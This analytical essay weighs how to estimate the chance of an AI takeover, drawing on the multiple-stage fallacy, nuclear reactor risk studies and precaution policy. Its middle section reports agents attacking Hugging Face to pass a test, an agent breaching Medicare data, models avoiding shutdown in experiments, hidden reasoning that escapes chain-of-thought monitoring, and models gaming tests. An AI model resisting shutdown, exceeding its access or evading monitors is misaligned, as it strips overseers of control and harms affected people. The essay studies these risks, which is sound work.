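In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump got through the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would get through the last two. Prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won. Yudkowsky used the case in 2016 to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a middling probability and multiplies them to get a tiny overall probability.

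His main complaint is that people do not really imagine the earlier stages having happened. A candidate who has won four stages is probably more popular than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to win the fifth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate has hidden strengths and wins each stage with a probability of 95%, and an 80% chance that he is weak and wins each with a probability of about 39%. Before the contest starts, his chance of winning any given stage is 50%. If the stages were independent, he would win all six 1.6% of the time. Because they are not, he wins all six about 15% of the time, nearly always because he is strong. If he has already won four, his chance of winning the last two is 83%.

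This kind of link makes the true total higher than the one calculated by assuming the steps are independent, while an early step that provokes a correction, as in the example of the clumsy AIs, makes it lower. Nobody can tell whether the calculated total is too high or too low without examining how the steps affect each other.

Yudkowsky's second complaint is that a longer list of steps tends to produce a smaller product, because people hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by splitting the scenario into more steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, and twenty to about 1%.

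Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did account for the earlier steps, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another participant in the discussion, who had competed in a large forecasting tournament, said its best forecasters used the method all the time. They have a point, because the multiplication is correct. The errors come from the numbers people put into it, since it is close to impossible to properly imagine that twenty-nine unlikely things have already gone well before estimating the thirtieth.

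Carlsmith knew of the problem and reworked his argument with three steps instead of six. He gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is only a weak check, since he admits he had grown used to the six-step version. He also warns that a shorter list can hide how many separate things have to happen.

The third mistake is to leave out other routes to the same end. Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he describes. Developers might build advanced planners out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or might release a dangerous one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. If there were two more independent routes with a 3% chance each, the total would be

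1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97) ≈ 11%

But a pessimist can misuse this sum, just as a sceptic can misuse the product. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe, even if the pessimist has no good reason to put any of them as high as 5%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this error, which is the reverse of the one Yudkowsky complained about.

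### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four kinds of story in which humanity survives AI. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people may ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable the systems that would.

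Humanity needs only one of these stories to come true, so a catastrophe requires all four to fail. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each given that the earlier stories have failed.

| Chance that each story fails | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |

Carlsmith's argument has the same mathematical form. His first step requires that no scientific barrier prevents people from building advanced planners, his third and fourth are mostly about AIs' goals, and his fifth is about whether people can stop them. But readers of the two arguments answer different questions. Someone asked "Will AI do a trillion dollars of damage and go on to disempower everyone?" may give a low probability because a lot would have to go wrong. Someone asked "Will people manage to ban this research?" may also give a low probability,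 because a lot would have to go right. A low probability implies that a catastrophe is improbable in the first case but likely in the second.

Readers can use the two lists to check whether their own opinions are consistent. Anyone who accepts 5% on Carlsmith's list and 66% on the other, even after allowing for two differences between the lists, has contradictory opinions and should work out which answers to change. Carlsmith's list stops at 2070, while the survival stories concern the far future. Carlsmith also counts a permanent loss of power as a catastrophe, even if people live on.

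The complaints about stages also apply to the survival stories. Dividing "people detect and disable dangerous systems" into detection by companies, by governments and by other AIs adds factors and lowers their product. The stories may well be linked. If AI is easy to improve, scientific barriers will fail and people will also have less time to learn how to control it. But alarming progress might make a ban more likely.

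### The Reactor Safety Study

No one can yet check these products against actual outcomes. Nuclear engineers multiplied probabilities in the same way before any American commercial reactor had melted down, and several reactors around the world have melted down since.

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that in 1965 a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower rate, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, saw that the figures were impossible. It later attributed much of the error to failures with a common cause, such as a mechanic servicing two pumps in the same wrong way.

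The commission tried again in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people in a three-year study that cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. His team used event trees to follow thousands of possible accidents forward from a first failure. To estimate how often each safety system would fail, they worked backwards from its failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

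The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said this could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. It acknowledged that its list of important accidents could not be proved complete, but said it was unlikely to have missed one. Its summary stated that 100 reactors were no more likely to kill 1,000 people than a meteorite was.

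The NRC then asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but not of how Rasmussen's team had used it. They could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure its error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had probably underestimated failures with a common cause. It had also ignored operators' ability to improvise, which they had done during the Browns Ferry fire, and nobody knew which of these errors was larger.

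One calculation in the study shows how much the probability of a scenario depends on whether its steps are linked. Some reactors shut down by pushing control rods into the core, and the team calculated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail.

| Assumption | Chance that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| The rods fail independently, each 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| When one rod fails, the others fail with it 1% of the time | 1 in a million |
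| The study's answer, the geometric mean of the two | 1 in a billion |
| The ordinary average of the two | about 1 in 2 million |

Lewis and colleagues thought the first assumption absurd and saw no reason to average it with the second, especially since the choice of average alone changes the answer by a factor of 500. They preferred to give honest upper and lower limits when nobody has the data for a single figure. However, the wider result was affected less than this example suggests. A later estimate put the chance of a failed shutdown at only four or five times the study's figure. That estimate drew on a test that had found a German reactor's shutdown system out of order.

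### Three Mile Island and after

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later came the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

The accident supported part of the study. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had worried engineers most. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC was not giving small leaks and human error enough attention in its research or its rules. At Three Mile Island, pumps failed first, but the core melted because of a small leak through a stuck valve and the operators' mistakes. The study was also right that the reactor building would hold nearly all the radioactive material after such an accident. But it did not include an accident sequence in which operators misread their instruments and turned off the pumps they needed. The team had studied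 only two reactors in detail, neither of the Three Mile Island design.

One meltdown was not enough to show whether the estimated rate was right. Lewis and colleagues cite 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience with similar reactors. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in those 659 would be about 3%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, it would be about 15%. The accident therefore favoured the higher rate by only about 5 to 1.

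The longer record fits the calculations less well. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Rose and Sweeting counted past meltdowns around the world, estimated a rate of 1 per 3,704 reactor-years, and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from earlier accidents. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, concluded that, under some simplifying assumptions, the record rules out the industry's calculated frequencies with very high confidence.

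| | Chance of core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000, with a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| World record, as counted by Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,704 |
| Recent calculations for older American plants, on average | about 1 in 42,000 |
| Recent calculations for similar Japanese plants, on average | about 1 in 400,000 |

The observed worldwide rate is about 5.4 times the study's estimate, just outside its stated range. The comparison is rough because the world's reactors include designs the study did not cover, such as the one at Chernobyl. Forty years later, Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, judged the study's frequencies "more or less right". Science Applications, Inc., a contractor, had argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the estimate was probably 12 times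 too high. But it also thought the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, so it agreed with the Lewis review that the study's team had been overconfident.

The last two rows come from Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*. The plants have broadly similar designs, so Narukawa and colleagues doubt the Japanese ones are really ten times safer. Japan has added emergency equipment since Fukushima, but an earlier assessment found that its special backup facilities only about halve the risk. Much of the gap seems to come from the failure rates analysts assume for pumps and generators, and from how they model each accident. These figures also leave out earthquakes and tsunamis. At Fukushima, emergency power was still working after the earthquake, but a single tsunami then disabled safety systems at several reactors, leading to three meltdowns.

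Engineers can test a pump thousands of times, but the probability they calculate for a whole accident still depends heavily on how they choose to link the steps. People who multiply the probabilities of the steps in an AI catastrophe have no comparable tests for most of them. Lewis and colleagues accepted the use of judgement where data were missing. They compared it to the betting odds on a horse race, which match the results remarkably well over time because the people who set them have seen a great many races. They advised extra caution about steps nobody has experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's main vessel. Carlsmith's fifth step, in which AI systems go from causing a trillion dollars of damage to controlling everyone, is one of these, and it is also one of the two steps that affect his total most.

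## The evidence for each step of an AI takeover scenario

For AI to take control of the world permanently, roughly five things would have to happen:

1. AI systems become able to overpower humanity if they try.
2. People deploy them widely as agents, which carry out plans with little supervision.
3. Some of these agents have goals that conflict with human control.
4. The agents act on those goals, and nobody stops them in time.
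5. Humans never regain control.

Carlsmith's six steps are similar, and he multiplies their probabilities in the same way, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Researchers can measure progress towards the first step every few months, but nobody has observed anything like the fifth.

### Reaching the needed abilities

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

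log-odds of success = *b* × log(*h*/*t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* reflects how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time, so METR calls *h* the agent's 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

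In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a new task set with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold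 increase per year.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

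Evidence from mathematics does not depend on anyone's estimate of task length. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published the proof with a version that a computer can check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November and was also found with AI. A year earlier, experts had given AI only a 60% chance of helping to solve any of those problems by 2040.

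Computers can check proofs and the results of most software tasks, which makes it easy to train models on this work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much in other work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models came much closer than those of a year earlier. Hong (2026) tried six leading models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

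Agents also do worse on the work that AI companies give them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on such work is therefore probably a few hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents at OpenAI have an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes, while an extrapolation from METR's data gives one 33 times as long. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

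None of these tests includes a determined opponent. People would fight back against an AI that tried to overpower them, and much of the fight would be in the physical world, whereas a conjecture doesn't get harder to prove because someone is working on it. The break-in at Hugging Face was a closer test because the agents had to get past real defences, but it took place entirely on computers.

Evidence about this step can also be reassuring. In late 2025 METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extrapolated its time horizon six months ahead, and concluded that further development over that period would pose low risk if trends held. Such a conclusion soon goes out of date. A time horizon that stopped growing for years despite heavy investment would be more lasting evidence against the first step, as would models that kept failing at judgement while they improved at everything else.

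### Deployment as agents

People already use agents on a large scale. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's statement that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with the company's personal agent in a month and a half.

AI companies also use agents to develop AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers work with coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on agents, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and decide whether to release a system. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For a takeover, the agents would also need access that they could use to seize control.

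Competition gives companies a reason to grant that access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports a possible doubling of the pace, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster. A company this worried about helping its rivals will also find it hard to slow down alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the technical methods proposed for making agents accept shutdown considerably reduce their performance. If so, a company that adopts one of these methods puts itself at a disadvantage.

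Evidence against this step would include companies giving up profitable uses of agents after an incident, or laws that kept agents out of weapons, power grids and AI development. OpenAI's conduct in July is evidence for it, because the company resumed testing three days after its agents crashed a server.

### Goals that conflict with control

Laboratory experiments have shown that training can give a model an aim nobody intended, such as getting a high score by cheating, and that a model which learns to cheat may also misbehave on unrelated tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had an aim of this kind, though they were not part of an experiment designed to study misbehaviour. But wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting lasting power over people, and the general arguments that the first leads to the second have gaps.

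Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would make many goals much harder to achieve. An agent that resists shutdown during ordinary work might therefore accept shutdown if continuing would lead to a catastrophe.

The best evidence against this step would be to examine a model's goals with a reliable method and find no dangerous ones. It would also be evidence if models behaved well when they had a real opportunity to seize power and did not suspect a test, but this would be difficult to arrange safely.

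### Stopping it in time

People can stop an attempt to seize control if

time to notice + time to respond < time the AI needs

In the incidents of 2026, warnings took weeks or months to reach people who could act on them. OpenAI's staff saw early signs of forbidden communication about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face needed only days to lock the agents out, but OpenAI then took another week to connect the attack with its own agents. In June an OpenAI agent had also got into a portal for Australian Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September.

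Nobody knows how long an AI would need, and a week may be a long time. A thousand agents running day and night for a week do 168,000 hours of work, though much of it might be useless or repetitive. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 84 years to do as many. The delay at Hugging Face did little harm because the agents there weren't trying to take over anything.

The simplest way to stop an agent is to switch it off. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

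| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with it | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | | | 67% |
| Comply before any other instruction | | | 2% |

Where Thorstad reports it, the table gives the share of runs in which each model still resisted shutdown after a clearer instruction. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated this resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should shut themselves down.

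Thorstad concludes that developers should make shutdown requests clear, and that the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophes, because nothing important was at stake and most of the trouble came from one model. This seems right for these models. But a clearer instruction works only on an agent that gives weight to instructions, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the attack was outside their task.

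People also supervise agents by reading their chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that models write down as they work. A model that can do more without writing anything down is harder to supervise this way. Researchers who studied this ability had expected models to manage tasks of about 30 minutes without written reasoning by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's model can already manage tasks of roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

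Companies could collect much better evidence about this step through surprise drills. One team would secretly set an agent to misbehave and hide its tracks, and another would try to catch it. If the second team kept succeeding within minutes as the agents became more capable, that would be strong evidence that people could stop a real attempt.

### Whether it would last

Even if people survive an AI takeover, direct evidence that it is permanent is almost impossible to get. A hundred years of AI rule would not prove that people could never regain control.

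Researchers can study how far AI depends on people. Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people currently mine the materials, run the factories and repair the machines. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. This is good evidence that an AI with long-term plans would not kill everyone yet. It is weaker evidence against a catastrophe caused by an AI that kept some people working for it, or by one that did not care about its own survival. The dependence will shrink as companies build better robots. Engineers could track it by estimating how long a data centre would run without human help and which parts of the supply chain can already run without people.

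War games are another kind of evidence. The AI Futures Project used them to prepare *AI 2027*. Players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems, and a game may reveal a weakness that nobody had considered, as French exercises did before 1940. But the organizers choose the rules, so the share of games that end in a takeover is not an estimate of how likely a takeover is. The people who play the AI also can't think of everything that a more intelligent system would.

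*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that a collapse from which humanity never recovers is possible but extremely improbable. This is reassuring if the AI systems stop working in the collapse, but much less so if they keep working and try to stay in control. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

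No human government has lasted forever, which is mildly reassuring about whether an AI takeover would be permanent. Rulers die, allies desert them and foreign powers intervene. But an AI ruler would not age, and copies of one system might never turn against each other, so some of these threats might not apply. Evidence against permanence would include proof that people could run essential services without AI and shut down large numbers of data centres even if the systems inside them resisted.

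### An update for two readers

The table sets each step against the kinds of evidence available for it.

| Step | Measurements | Real incidents | Experiments | Stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Time horizons, proofs, results on companies' own work | Successful hacking | Tests with longer and less checkable tasks | Human dominance over other species |
| Deployment | Users, spending, research done by agents | Tests resumed after warnings | Few | Competition in other industries |
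| Conflicting goals | No reliable method yet | Agents attacking others to pass a test | Models that learn to cheat | General arguments about power |
| Not stopped in time | A few detection times | Slow detection, no major damage | Shutdown tests | War games, computer security |
| Permanence | None | None | None | Dependence on human labour, war games, models of recovery |

Suppose two readers considered the scenario before any of this evidence existed. Assuming the earlier steps had happened, the sceptical reader gave each step a 20% chance and the worried reader gave it 80%. Both then update on the evidence using the same likelihood ratios, which are rough judgements. The ratio for the fourth step is one because people contained the attack on Hugging Face but were slow to understand it.

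| Step | Likelihood ratio | Sceptical reader, from 20% | Worried reader, from 80% | How many times higher the worried reader's figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 20 | 83% | 99% | 1.2 |
| Deployment | 50 | 93% | 99.5% | 1.1 |
| Conflicting goals | 3 | 43% | 92% | 2.2 |
| Not stopped in time | 1 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Permanence | 1 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| All five | | 1.3% | 58% | 44 |

Before considering the evidence, the sceptical reader's total was 0.03% and the worried reader's was 33%. The evidence multiplies the sceptical reader's total by about 41, with ability and deployment together accounting for a factor of about 19. Further evidence on those two steps could add little. Even if both became certain, the sceptical reader's total would rise only to 1.7% and the worried reader's to 59%.

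The readers began equally far apart on every step, and they now nearly agree where there is plenty of evidence. The last two steps account for a factor of 16 in the remaining 44-fold difference. Permanence, the fifth step, will probably stay in dispute the longest, because better monitoring and drills will produce evidence about the fourth step but little about the fifth. A finding in favour of permanence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the sceptical reader's total to 5.5%, and an equally strong finding against it would cut the worried reader's to 12%.

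Real forecasters show a similar pattern. In the 2023 study, the worried forecasters and the sceptics largely agreed about how capable AI would become this century, but their median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. They must therefore have disagreed mostly about later steps.

Quantitative models of AI risk have the most data for the first step. METR's six-month extrapolation and *AI 2027* both rely heavily on trends in ability. Such trends can considerably change the estimated overall risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert rated a catastrophe five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, but still unlikely.

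A sceptic can accept every entry in the first table and still expect things to go well. Optimists also predict that highly capable AI will be widely used, so among futures with powerful AI, evidence for the first two steps does not favour a bad outcome over a good one. On this view, the case for danger depends on the last three steps, where the evidence consists of staged experiments, a few incidents that did no major damage, and analogies. The view is fair, but it does not justify a very low estimate by itself, because the lack of evidence about permanence is no more a reason to choose 20% than 80%.

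The readers might also disagree about the likelihood ratios. Suppose the sceptical reader thinks the quick lockout at Hugging Face cuts the odds of failing to stop an AI to a third, while the worried reader thinks the missed warnings double those odds. The sceptical reader's total falls to 0.5% and the worried reader's rises to 65%. The same incident has then widened the gap between their estimates from 44-fold to about 127-fold. They could avoid some of this by agreeing before the next incident how quickly people would have to notice and contain it for it to count as reassuring.

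## Acting before there is a demonstration

The sceptical reader and the worried reader put the chance of a permanent AI takeover at 1.3% and 58%. They may still disagree years from now, but they can agree about what to do. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of a takeover is above 1%, both should support it. Regulators in other fields often act on dangers less likely than that.

### What other fields require

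| Danger | Level at which people act | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor core (United States) | Benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | The company has to satisfy the regulator before it may run the reactor |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | 1 in a billion hours of flight | The manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before airlines may carry passengers |
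| Asteroid impact | International warning at a 1% chance, for objects wider than 10 metres | Astronomers have to find the asteroid and calculate its path |
| Experiments that could make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic (US funding rules of 2017) | No number | Researchers have to show that the benefits justify the risk and that no safer method would do |

The aviation limit came from experience. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They assumed that about 100 possible faults could each destroy an airliner, so they allowed each fault to occur at most once per billion hours. Nobody can derive a limit for AI takeover this way, because there is no past rate to start from.

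The pathogen rules have no number because experts could not agree on even a rough one. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work on influenza in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who did such experiments, calculated that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. A rule that makes researchers defend each experiment can still work when estimates are this far apart, but its strictness depends on who judges the defence.

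The burden of proof can also shift from showing danger to showing safety. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, less than five months after another one had. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft within two days. The American regulator said it had no basis for doing the same, but grounded the aircraft on the third day, after new data suggested that the two crashes were alike. From then on Boeing had to show that the 737 MAX was safe, which took 20 months. In the first days, regulators with much the same evidence reached opposite decisions, largely because some wanted proof of danger and others proof of safety.

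Asteroids are a natural hazard that governments can't control by requiring permission, so they pay astronomers to look for them. NASA set out in 1998 to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, although nobody has ever seen one that size hit the Earth. In January 2025 astronomers issued a warning about 2024 YR4, which is roughly 60 metres wide, because its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 had passed 1%. The chance reached about 3% in February and fell almost to zero within days. Such a rise and fall is common. Astronomers start with a wide band of possible paths, and as they narrow it, the Earth takes up a larger share of the band until it falls outside. They could wait because they knew they would get better measurements years before the asteroid could hit.

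### When waiting is worth its cost

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility changes a decision. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when doing so would permanently destroy the wilderness. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value because they can still develop it later, even if they do not mind taking risks. A calculation that only compares the average results of developing and preserving the land misses this value.

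Suppose that going ahead with a technology brings a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 50 if it is not, and that there is a 1% chance of danger. Going ahead now is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

A delay that costs 0.1 would reveal 80% of dangers in time to stop. Only a 0.2% chance of disaster remains, so waiting is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.002 × 50 − 0.1 = 0.79

If the delay teaches nothing, people pay for it and then face the same gamble, which is worth 0.39.

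| Chance of danger | Go ahead now | Wait, and reveal 80% of dangers | Wait, and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 10% | −4.1 | −0.2 | −4.2 |

At a 0.1% chance of danger, the delay isn't worthwhile, although it would be if the loss were 1,000 instead of 50. At 10%, even the useful delay is not enough, because the test misses a fifth of the danger. The best choice is then not to go ahead, which is worth zero, unless someone can devise a better test. A test that caught 95% of dangers would make waiting worth 0.55. These figures leave out false alarms. At a 1% chance of danger, the useful delay would lose its whole advantage if the test also stopped about 30% of safe projects.

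Waiting therefore helps only if indirect evidence arrives in the meantime and people are willing to act on it. Someone who will accept only a demonstration gains nothing from a delay, because no demonstration will come before the decision, and so can only go ahead or refuse permanently.

With AI, evidence sometimes arrives too late to help. Anthropic (2026) reports that it supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Pausing until a study ends would solve the timing problem, but it would not help if the results were still ambiguous.

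### The risks of precaution

Governments adopted a mild form of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Some campaigners go further and would forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. Delaying AI could likewise delay medical treatments, and some patients would die waiting. A government strong enough to stop every AI project in the world might also abuse that power.

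In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for the danger that a response to a feared catastrophe does more harm than good. They think this danger is high in the study of existential risk because the field's most influential ideas come from a small, unrepresentative group, and some in that group believe almost anything is worth sacrificing for a vast technological future. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions and to let a much wider public judge which risks are worth taking.

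Sunstein's objection is decisive against a rule that considers the risks on only one side. It has little force against the Rio version, which only rejects a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures, and already requires those measures to be cost-effective. Sunstein later defended a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible harms. Extinction is permanent, whereas people can end a five-year delay that turns out to be unnecessary, though they can't bring back those who died in the meantime. This argument for caution is weaker when the precaution is itself hard to undo, as a worldwide surveillance system might be.

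Any form of the principle must also exclude invented dangers. Otherwise, someone could make up a catastrophe that the thousandth visit to the Moon would cause, and the principle would ban the visit. The natural test is whether any indirect evidence supports the claim that the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justified probability would be a stricter test.

Sometimes looking for the evidence is dangerous. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes "recipes for ruin", which are simple, inexpensive ways to cause immense destruction. A sceptic can fairly call them speculation, and a scientist will then be tempted to prove that one exists, but Nielsen thinks scientists should resist. He recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor once told a journalist, without giving details, that there was a very simple way to make a crude atomic bomb. Another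 physicist read the interview and worked out the design. Mirror bacteria raise a similar problem, because the most conclusive way to test whether they could spread would be to make them.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the work of 96 experts advising governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in what AI can do may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk. Bengio notes two ways in which companies and governments are trying to ease the dilemma. Some frameworks call for safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to give evidence of safety before they release a model. Only the second kind blocks the release of a model that nobody has managed to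 assess.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that early action can entrench measures that don't work. It also reports that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not wait for anyone to show harm. Most such practices are still voluntary.

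Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that lawmakers who demand too much evidence will make evidence harder to get. One of their examples is California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Casper and colleagues distinguish limits on what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a limit, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a rule about process. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone limits, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner.

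Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence whether or not the danger is real. Governments would set up institutes to study AI. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, document how to shut a model down and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who report violations. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine measures fully in place and five partly in place. The United States and Britain each had only one fully in place, a government institute.

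Developers have reasons not to produce this evidence unless the law requires it. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that companies should not write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice will have little evidence to show a government, even if its product is dangerous.

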